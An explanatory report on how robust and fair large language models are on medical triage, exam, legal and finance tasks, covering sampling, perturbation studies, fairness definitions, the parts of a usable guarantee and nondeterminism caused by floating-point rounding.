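# Robustness and fairness of large language models on specialised tasks, and why users find it hard to obtain guarantees

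## What robustness, fairness and a guarantee mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and favour answers that people prefer. The result is a general tool, but many organisations now use it for specialised tasks, which are narrow, defined jobs such as answering medical questions, screening job applicants or reading legal texts. The user is the person or organisation that relies on the model's answers. Users usually pay a provider, the company that runs the model, for access.

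A robust model gives the same correct answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. A fair model does not treat people differently because of their race, sex or income. A guarantee is a statement about either property that also holds for cases nobody has tested.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide, from each patient's message, whether that patient should come in today. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and a panel of ten physicians whether a patient needed an in-person visit, along with two related questions. Across the three questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time on the original wording of the cases, while the physicians themselves matched it 90.5% of the time. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study's figures are more useful for illustrating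 the ideas than for describing the products now on sale.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google Cloud estimates in *Content generation parameters* that a token is about four characters long. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

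Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program that always picks the likeliest token will write "all" every time. Text produced in this way tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers usually have the program sample instead, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score u by τ before applying softmax:

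P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. The most likely word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5, and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

Suppose that, for one patient's message, the clinic's model computes a score of 1.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", with no other token in contention. At τ = 1 the probability of "yes" is 57%, so if the clinic sent the identical message a hundred times, it would get "no" about 43 times. At τ = 0.1 it would get "no" about five times. At zero it would in theory never get "no", though Google Cloud warns that a little variation remains. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable but doesn't make it correct. If this patient can safely stay at home, the model will give the wrong answer almost every time at a temperature of zero.

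Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the program draws every token of that reasoning in the same way. The chance of a final "yes" is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. No single softmax calculation gives this chance, so the practical way to estimate it is to ask the same question many times and count the "yes" answers.

### Query access and open weights

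A user with query access can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the values it computes internally. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, read the probability of every token, retrain the model, and keep an unchanged copy for years. Four of the five models in the triage study have open weights, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not.

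Query access has narrowed in one respect. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove the temperature setting and the options that return token probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out the temperature, on models that always reason. A clinic that uses one of these models therefore cannot set the temperature to zero or look up the 57%, and can only pay for repeated answers.

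The difference in access also determines which assurances a user can pursue. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, point out that the established tools for verifying neural networks need access to the model's internals and lose so much precision on larger models that their results become inconclusive. Some remedies also need access to the weights. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem with reworded prompts to a systematic shift in the outputs of the network's modules. They correct the shift with a short round of further training, which a user with only query access cannot do alone.

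Researchers can have all of a model's weights and still not understand how it works. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, concludes that theory lags so far behind engineering that researchers must treat the models largely as black boxes. This presumably applies to models with public weights too.

### Robustness

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2025, defines robustness as keeping up performance and consistency across a wide range of prompts, however users phrase their questions. The survey separates natural changes in the input from adversarial ones, which someone makes in order to cause an error. That distinction leads to two different quantities. Let x stand for a patient's message, t for a harmless edit to it, and q(t(x)) for the probability that the model answers the edited message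 correctly. With E for an average,

Average-case robustness = Eₓ Eₜ [ q(t(x)) ]

Worst-case robustness = Eₓ [ minₜ q(t(x)) ]

Average-case robustness is the share of correct answers over the messages and edits that the clinic expects to see. Worst-case robustness is the share of correct answers when each message is given its most damaging edit. The two can differ greatly. If every message has twenty plausible wordings and the model always fails on one of them, average-case robustness is 95% and worst-case robustness is zero.

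A clinic whose patients write as they please will care mostly about the average. The minimum matters more once somebody has a reason to look for wording that the model handles badly, such as a patient who has learned which phrases secure an appointment. The minimum is also much harder to establish, because no one can find the worst text by trying them all. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10 to the power of 10,000 possible texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

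Some tests measure a point in between. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions, and collected six answers to each question. If c of the six are correct, ordinary accuracy is c/6. A stricter score is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct, which is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83% and a strict score of 33%. Multiplying the strict scores of a family's four versions gives the chance that all sixteen answers are correct.

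On that scale GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the rest from questions it answered correctly on only some attempts. These percentages do not carry over to a clinic, because at least one model had already failed each question beforehand and most of the wrong answers concerned images. But in a clinic too, small error rates add up quickly for anyone who needs every answer to be right.

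In the clinic, a robustness failure might be a model answering "yes" to a patient who reports chest tightness since last night, worse on the stairs, and "no" to another who reports the same facts in a chattier style. When Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases in a more colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

Whether an edit is harmless is a medical judgement, because a rewrite can introduce a clinically relevant change. The study therefore includes a second analysis of only the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over two edits of tone and two of gender, accuracy on the visit question still fell by 6.0 points for GPT-4o and 16.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 0.2 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' own accuracy rose by half a point. An unchanged verdict does not prove that two texts are medically equivalent,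 a limitation acknowledged in the study, but it gives the clinic a workable standard for when the model's answer should also stay the same.

The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after an edit, is easier to compute because it does not require knowing the right answer. It is not enough on its own because it does not measure whether answers are correct. A model that tells every patient to come in, whether or not they need to, has a flip rate of zero.

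### Fairness

Researchers use two main families of definition. Counterfactual fairness compares a case with an altered copy of itself. By the definition in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a model is fair with respect to an attribute if its output f stays the same for every pair of inputs that are identical except for that attribute:

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every case x and all attribute values a and b

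Two such inputs form a counterfactual pair. The clinic's model would be unfair in this way if a man and a woman sent messages describing the same headache in the same words and it called in only the man.

Applying the definition takes some care because sex is sometimes medically relevant, as with lower abdominal pain, and a different answer may then be correct. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore leave out prompts in which the attribute is relevant to the answer, and the triage study drops cases that contain gender-specific terms before swapping the patient's gender.

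Sampling causes a further difficulty. If the probability of "yes" is 57% for the man and 57% for the woman, the model treats them identically, and yet a single answer to each message will differ about 49% of the time. A single mismatched pair is therefore very weak evidence of bias. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) deals with this by comparing whole batches of answers and allowing a tolerance ε:

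E[ T(answers for group a, answers for group b) ] ≤ ε

where T measures how much the two batches differ.

Swapping a word is also a narrower test than the causal one it is based on, which considers what the model would have decided if the patient had always been a woman, with any resulting differences in her medical record. *CAFP* (2026) notes that this requires a model of causes and effects that is often unavailable or impossible to verify.

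Group fairness compares rates between populations. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists the common criteria, which apply equally well to text. Here, Ŷ = 1 means the model's output is "come in", Y = 1 means the patient needs to come in, and A is the patient's group.

- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=b)
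- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, plus the same equality among patients with Y = 0

Suppose 40% of patients over seventy and 10% of patients under thirty need a visit. A model that is always right calls in those same percentages, so it satisfies equalised odds but violates statistical parity. These criteria can conflict when groups differ in their underlying rates. For triage, equal opportunity is probably the criterion to require, because it gives urgent cases in both groups the same chance of being seen. No real system can be expected to achieve exact equality. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), which applies group fairness to the models that score a language model's answers, requires average scores to match only within a tolerance.

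A model can pass a counterfactual test and still fail a group test. Suppose patients with little schooling write shorter messages, and the model misses more urgent cases when messages are short. The messages don't mention education, so a tester has nothing to swap, but the miss rate is still higher for patients with little schooling. To detect this, the clinic would have to record each patient's education and outcome. Counterfactual tests need only edited text, which may explain much of their appeal to researchers.

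### What a guarantee has to state

A sales claim that a model is "95% accurate" guarantees nothing until the clinic knows what the number refers to. Chaudhary and colleagues put most of the necessary parts into one line, in their certificate for bias:

C(Δ, D, L) = Pr[ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ], for sets of prompts P₁, …, Pₛ drawn at random from Δ

Here L is the model, Δ is a distribution of counterfactual prompts, and D is a checker that returns zero when it finds no bias in the answers. The method draws many sets of prompts from Δ, counts how often the checker returns zero, and computes a range that contains the true probability of a zero with a chosen level of confidence. It needs only query access to the model. The certificate describes average behaviour over Δ, so a rare but very damaging prompt can have little effect on the computed range.

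A usable guarantee states five things.

1. Which inputs it covers. A bound computed on messages in English does not extend to messages in Polish.
2. Which property the outputs must have. Agreement with physicians, stability under rewording and equal miss rates between groups are separate properties, and a model may have one without the others. The inputs and the property together make up the specification.
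3. Who or what checks the property. In the triage study a majority of three physicians sets the standard. Kelly and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and an audit by yet another model flagged 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. A guarantee can be no better than its checker.
4. How certain it is. A proof leaves no room for chance, whereas a sample supports a claim only at some level of confidence.
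5. Which version of the model it applies to, with which settings. Google retired one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and redirected requests for it to a successor before Kelly and colleagues could evaluate it. Settings matter as well: Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all sixteen answers right in 35.3% of families at low reasoning effort and in 67.6% at its highest. Anthropic warns that a request with no stated effort level runs one level higher after a move from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

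A complete guarantee for the clinic might be that the September release of the model, run at high effort, agrees with a majority of three physicians on at least 93% of messages, with 95% confidence. It would apply to messages drawn at random from those that adult patients send to this clinic and reworded by a stated procedure. This guarantee covers accuracy under rewording, but the remaining 7% of messages could still come mostly from one group of patients. To rule that out, the clinic would need a second guarantee about miss rates.

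Users can seek assurance of several kinds, which differ in how many of the five parts they pin down:

- A statistical bound uses a random sample of tested cases to limit how often the model fails on further cases of the same kind.
- A mathematical proof establishes that every output within a stated range has a stated property.
- A promised error rate comes from a system that offers several answers, or withholds its answer, often enough to keep mistakes below a chosen level.
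- Proof of which model answered links a response to a particular set of weights, so that the user knows whether earlier test results apply to it.
- A contract or a law gives the user a claim against the provider, or obliges the provider to test the model and disclose the results.

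## How rewording a medical question changes the answer

Researchers measure robustness mainly by perturbation testing. They ask a model a question with a known answer, edit the question so that they still know the right answer, and ask again. Medicine suits this method because licensing examinations provide thousands of questions with answer keys.

How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how the question is changed. In tests from autumn 2026, good open-weight models kept almost all their accuracy when the answer options changed order, but lost 10 to 16 percentage points when the correct option was missing. Across fourteen models, average accuracy fell by 31 points when researchers hid the options, although the test's design accounts for part of that fall. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

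### The method

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, use a simple case as an illustration. A scan shows a dilated, inflamed appendix, and the model must choose between appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis and diverticulitis. A tester can edit such a question in several ways:

| Kind of edit | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The patient describes the same findings in everyday language | Appendicitis |
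| Answer format | "None of the above" replaces "appendicitis" | None of the above |
| Answer format | The tester hides the options | Appendicitis, in free text |
| Option order | Appendicitis moves from A to C | C |
| Added context | The patient mentions a friend whose similar pain was pancreatitis | Appendicitis |
| Later turn | After a correct answer, the user writes that a senior doctor suspects pancreatitis | Appendicitis |

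The hard part is making sure the expected response is right. If "appendicitis" is removed from the list, a clinician might still defend one of the remaining options, so careful studies have clinicians review the edited questions. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, no physician saw two versions of the same case.

The tester then compares accuracy before and after the edit, and counts how many answers changed. Suppose that a share b of all questions goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, a share c from wrong to correct, and a share w from one wrong answer to another. Then

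Accuracy drop = b − c

Flip rate = b + c + w

Many of a model's answers can change even when its accuracy drops only slightly. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction turned 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct. Accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points, but 30% of answers switched between correct and wrong.

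Rewording questions can correct some answers and make others wrong, leaving overall accuracy about the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, which a hospital comparing only accuracy scores would have missed.

### When the correct option is missing

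Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set drawn from the US Medical Licensing Examination, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked all the edited questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

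Every model did worse on the edited version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57 (8.8 percentage points), OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points), and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). The other three models lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop. Each answer is worth 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little, but Bedi and colleagues report that even the two smallest drops were statistically significant.

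They argue that the edit leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions. They take the drop to suggest that models match patterns, linking the features of a case to an answer that usually goes with them and picking the next most familiar answer when that one is missing.

Separate evidence suggests that models exploit patterns in the answer options. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, showed three models the options without the question. The models typically chose the correct option 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Memory of the published questions seems to matter less. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked models to reconstruct hidden questions from the options alone. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, but they were also accurate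 on the questions they could not reconstruct.

Another possible explanation for the drop is that a model recognises that no option fits but still avoids the "none" option. Examination questions nearly always include a right answer, so choosing the closest match is usually a good strategy. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 17 models by replacing the right answer with an option whose wording they varied. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about half the time when it was worded "None of the Above", but 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The wrong diagnoses were the same each time, and pattern matching alone would not obviously produce such a difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models reluctant to withhold an answer, but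 they did not test this.

However, the three phrases are not quite equivalent. A model that has confidently ruled out every diagnosis should choose "none" rather than "I don't know", so some preference for "none" is reasonable. This does not justify choosing a wrong diagnosis.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to ask the model for a diagnosis without options first, then see whether it sticks to that diagnosis when given the options. Cocchieri and colleagues did this for several kinds of edit. Models departed from their own free-text answer most often when the correct option was missing from the list. This suggests that a good part of the drop probably comes from reluctance to choose "none" rather than from ignorance of the medicine.

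Under either explanation, if the clinic makes its model sort messages into a fixed list of categories, it should expect the model to put some patients who fit none of them in the wrong one.

Newer models still have this weakness. Du and colleagues replaced the correct option in 2,382 questions and tested 23 model configurations without letting them write out any reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 78.6% to 68.4% and Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 65.9%. Even on questions they had originally answered correctly, these two models only detected that the answer was missing 73% and 71% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes a harder set of medical questions with images. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eleven models tested on it, but still gave an answer to 54% of the questions whose correct answer was missing.

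These drops are much smaller than the 38 points that Llama-3.3-70B lost in 2025, but at least as large as the 9 and 16 points that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and the models in the 2025 study could reason before answering. Reasoning seems to help somewhat, since Guo and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made them recognise a missing answer more often, by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 points depending on the question set. Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the gap between how often models found a right answer and how often they noticed its absence grew with model size.

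### Getting every version right

ReMedQA, like *Humanity's First Exam*, measures how often a model answers every version of a question correctly. Cocchieri and colleagues built it from 3,154 questions, each in seven versions. One is the standard multiple-choice question. Others put the correct option in position D, remove the letters, use Roman numerals, ask for the three wrong options, or replace the correct option with "None of the provided options". The last version has no options at all. They define two scores:

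ReAcc = share of questions answered correctly in all seven versions

ReCon = share of questions given the same answer in all seven versions, right or wrong

| Model | Average accuracy over the seven versions | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
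| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the best of the eleven models tested, answered 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven versions. If its errors had been spread at random over questions and versions, that figure would have been about 30%, so the errors cluster on particular questions.

The low ReAcc scores are weaker evidence of general instability than they appear. A model's ReAcc score cannot exceed its score on the question version it handles worst. For GPT-5-mini, that was the version with the missing answer, where it scored 64.1%, compared with at least 80.8% on each of the others. Most of the gap between 84.4% and 58.0% therefore reflects the "none" problem. Cocchieri and colleagues also ran each version only once and sampled the reasoning models' answers in the usual way, so some answers would have changed without any edit. They kept reasoning effort low or medium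 to save money, which may have lowered the scores too.

Medical training did not clearly help. The study includes three small models adapted for medicine and the general models they came from, and in two of the three pairs the medical version had the lower ReAcc.

### Hidden options

Clinicians diagnose patients without a list of four possible answers, so a model's accuracy without options is closer to what a clinic needs to know. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. With options, the best models reached 94.7% on MedQA. Without options, the fourteen models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models lost the most.

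Lucky guesses explain only about six of the 31 points. A model that could answer 76% of the questions without guessing, and picked at random from four options on the rest, would score 82%. The options also help because a model can rule some out or recognise a term it would not have produced itself.

The marking probably accounts for more. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians review similar decisions by two other models, which often rejected diagnoses that the clinicians considered close to the reference. Some examination questions also make little sense without their options. Cocchieri and colleagues removed such questions and used a second judge to accept correct answers that matched no option. GPT-5-mini then still scored above 80% without options. The loss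 for a good model in a real clinic is therefore probably well below 31 points, though these studies don't allow an exact estimate.

### Option order

Sadanandan and Behzadan also reordered the options on the 4,183 entrance-exam questions. MedGemma-4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average, and 72.9% of the time under the worst kind of reordering. In one example, it answered "B" both before and after the reordering, even though "B" was now a different diagnosis. The model got fewer than half of the questions right in their original order, and a model that is often uncertain may be more likely to choose by position.

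Larger recent models do far better. In the tests by Du and colleagues, which cover 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets, reordering the options changed 6.3% of Gemma4-31B's answers and 10.3% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Accuracy changed by less than one point for both. Replacing the option letters with numbers had even less effect. The answers were less stable when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option and took the option with the strongest "yes". This changed 12.4% of Gemma's answers and 16.9% of Qwen's, and lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points.

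Users who can only query a model can reduce the effect of option order by asking the same question with the options in several orders and taking the majority answer. On 1,000 questions, using four orders raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from an average of 45.1% to 49.0%, but quadrupled the number of requests.

### Tone, everyday language and typing errors

Rewording examination questions usually lowers accuracy only slightly. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents in 300 items from three datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average across four small models, and did not fall for GPT-4.1-nano. Word-for-word replacement can still cause errors. In one question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the rewrite changed the names of the blood tests, and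 two of the four models switched to a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues tested how tone affects GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 949 MedQA diagnosis questions with the answer options removed. Accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.7% when they added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, and to 59.6% when they instead rewrote the case in the first person. But the first edit changed whether the model's answer was correct on 13.6% of questions, and the second did so on 15.2%. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling must have caused some of these changes.

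Tone had a much larger effect in the triage study. A more colourful style lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 15.9 points, while MedGemma-27B lost at most 3.6 under any edit. Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. Tone may have more influence in triage because whether a patient should come in is a matter of degree, whereas an examination question usually contains one decisive finding that a change of style doesn't alter. Running the same test on current models would be more useful to a clinic than another examination score.

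Typing errors remain a problem for at least one model from 2026. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by less when it did not. The questions tested general reasoning, and accuracy fell most on arithmetic problems, so the figure may not apply to medical messages.

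MedGuard, a broader medical test with 1,000 expert-verified questions, includes misspellings and everyday language. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), 16 models scored consistently lower on it than on ordinary tests of medical knowledge. Instructions to behave safely brought only limited and inconsistent improvement, so a user cannot expect to fix the problem by adding them to the prompt.

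Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 2,697 real questions from an online medical service as plain, neutral case descriptions in the third person. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then listed possible diagnoses for the original and rewritten versions. The rewritten questions led to shorter lists with a higher share of plausible diagnoses, but those lists also left out more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones.

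The reference lists in this experiment were made up of conditions that at least two of three language models agreed on. Two clinicians checked 50 of the lists, and for ten of them both added at least one missing dangerous condition. Even so, the pattern was the same for all five models. It matters for triage, where missing a dangerous condition is usually worse than listing an unlikely one.

### False claims and later turns

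False information lowers accuracy more than informal language does. Zhao and Yang placed a false health claim in front of the same 300 items, with a note that evidence did not support it. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, five times the loss from everyday wording. Accuracy fell most on a task in which models judged whether a tweet favoured COVID-19 vaccination, without a reference text or a list of diagnoses to choose from. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 points on this task.

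The false claims changed about 19.5% of the answers from each of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano lost 8 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6, because more of GPT-4.1-nano's changes were from right to wrong. The samples are small, and Mistral-7B is the only one of the four models whose 95% confidence intervals with and without the false claims do not overlap.

Misleading material can also arrive after the model has answered. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, put all 1,273 MedQA test questions to five models, let each model answer, and then sent a follow-up message. They used three kinds of message:

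- A neutral request to think again, which served as a control. It barely affected four of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2% to 84.6% on average, mainly because of two prompts that asked it to check its assumptions or verify its reasoning.
- A suggestion that someone else, such as a senior clinician, preferred a particular wrong answer. GPT-4.1 fell only from 92.5% to 89.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 48.6%.
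- Several sentences of additional context, most of which supported a wrong answer or cast doubt on the right one. Every model lost more than 30% of its original accuracy on average. GPT-4.1 fell to 61.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 45.6%.

The most damaging version presented the context as text retrieved from a knowledge base, which reduced Claude Sonnet 4's score to 13.5% and GPT-4.1's to 47.8%. Many organisations connect their models to document collections in this way, so the result matters even when no user is trying to mislead the model.

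Manczak and colleagues interpret the results as a weakness specific to longer conversations, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wrong suggestions did far more harm in a follow-up than in an opening question for Claude Sonnet 4, but only slightly more for GPT-4.1. Their main comparison has no matching test of misleading context in an opening question, so the content may have caused most of the effect regardless of when it appeared.

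Some of the drop may also be reasonable. GPT-4.1 wrote the most damaging passages under instructions to be medically accurate, support the second most likely option and not contradict the correct answer. A careful doctor might waver too after reading several accurate sentences favouring a rival diagnosis. Giving physicians the same follow-ups, as the triage study did with its edits, would show how much of the drop is reasonable.

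All these follow-up messages were fixed before the model replied. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack, in which an automated attacker chose each new edit after reading the model's previous answers. Within five rounds, it overturned a median of 94% of initially correct MedQA answers, and 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model. These figures are close to a measure of worst-case robustness and do not estimate the error rate that ordinary patients would encounter.

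## Why the same question can get different answers

A model can give different answers to the same question. One cause is the deliberate use of random sampling to choose tokens. The other is rounding in the server's arithmetic, which can change answers even at a temperature of zero.

Sampling alone would be easy to reproduce. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, using a formula, so the same seed and the same probabilities always produce the same tokens. But rounding makes the probabilities vary slightly between runs, so the same seed can produce different tokens.

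### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.003 and 0.003.

Small numbers first: 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.006, then 1.00 + 0.006 = 1.006, which rounds to 1.01

Large number first: 1.00 + 0.003 = 1.003, which rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.003 again gives 1.00

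*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 gives about 1.008 in one order and exactly 1 in another.

A language model computes its scores by summing thousands of numbers, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the order of addition for the same request.

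Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, identifies this dependence on the batch as the main cause. Yuan and colleagues had instead attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. As evidence against that explanation, the post shows that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives identical results every time, but the first row of the answer changes if the chip computes that row alone. A server that received the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers, but an individual user has no control over the other requests.

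Most of these differences don't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the next one. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with different settings, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program wrote "have" instead. Since the model computes each token from all the text before it, the two answers could differ from that point on.

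Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the responses diverged further after that point.

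Models that reason before answering write more text, so they encounter more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran small models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the twelve combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason at length, it was 1.7 points. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.0 point, so much of the 9.2 is probably due to the small size of the first test.

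A model's final answer changes much less often than its text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with sampling switched off. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 of the problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

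### Evidence from law and finance

Models' answers vary much more on contested legal cases, which lack the single clear answer of a school mathematics problem. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split over who should win. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per case, at a temperature of zero.

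Stability here means the share of the 20 calls that return the more common answer. If a model favours one party 14 times and the other six times, its stability on that case is 70%. A model is unstable on a case if its stability is below 100%.

| Model | Cases with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

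A case counts as unstable if even one of 20 answers differs from the rest. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, 20 calls have a 64% chance of producing both answers, while two calls have only about a 10% chance. The table therefore doesn't mean that half of Gemini's answers would change on a second call. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause of the instability because the models are proprietary. They also tested o1, which always samples at a temperature of 1, and found it unstable on 14 of 50 cases.

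A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently. A lawyer who asks once will see a competent argument for one side and no sign that asking again might produce an answer for the other. Trying the question on a second model isn't a reliable test, because the models were mostly unstable on different cases.

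All of these models are now old, but newer ones also vary. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 30 items from legal documents three times under each of four set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the labels differed in between 0% and 10% of comparisons between identical requests. Open-ended work is less repeatable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts the legal issues from court judgments. Two runs on the same 50 judgments, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, each produced about 80 issues, of which 63 matched. For the legal references attached to those 63 issues, the two runs differed from each other about as much as the model differed from human annotators.

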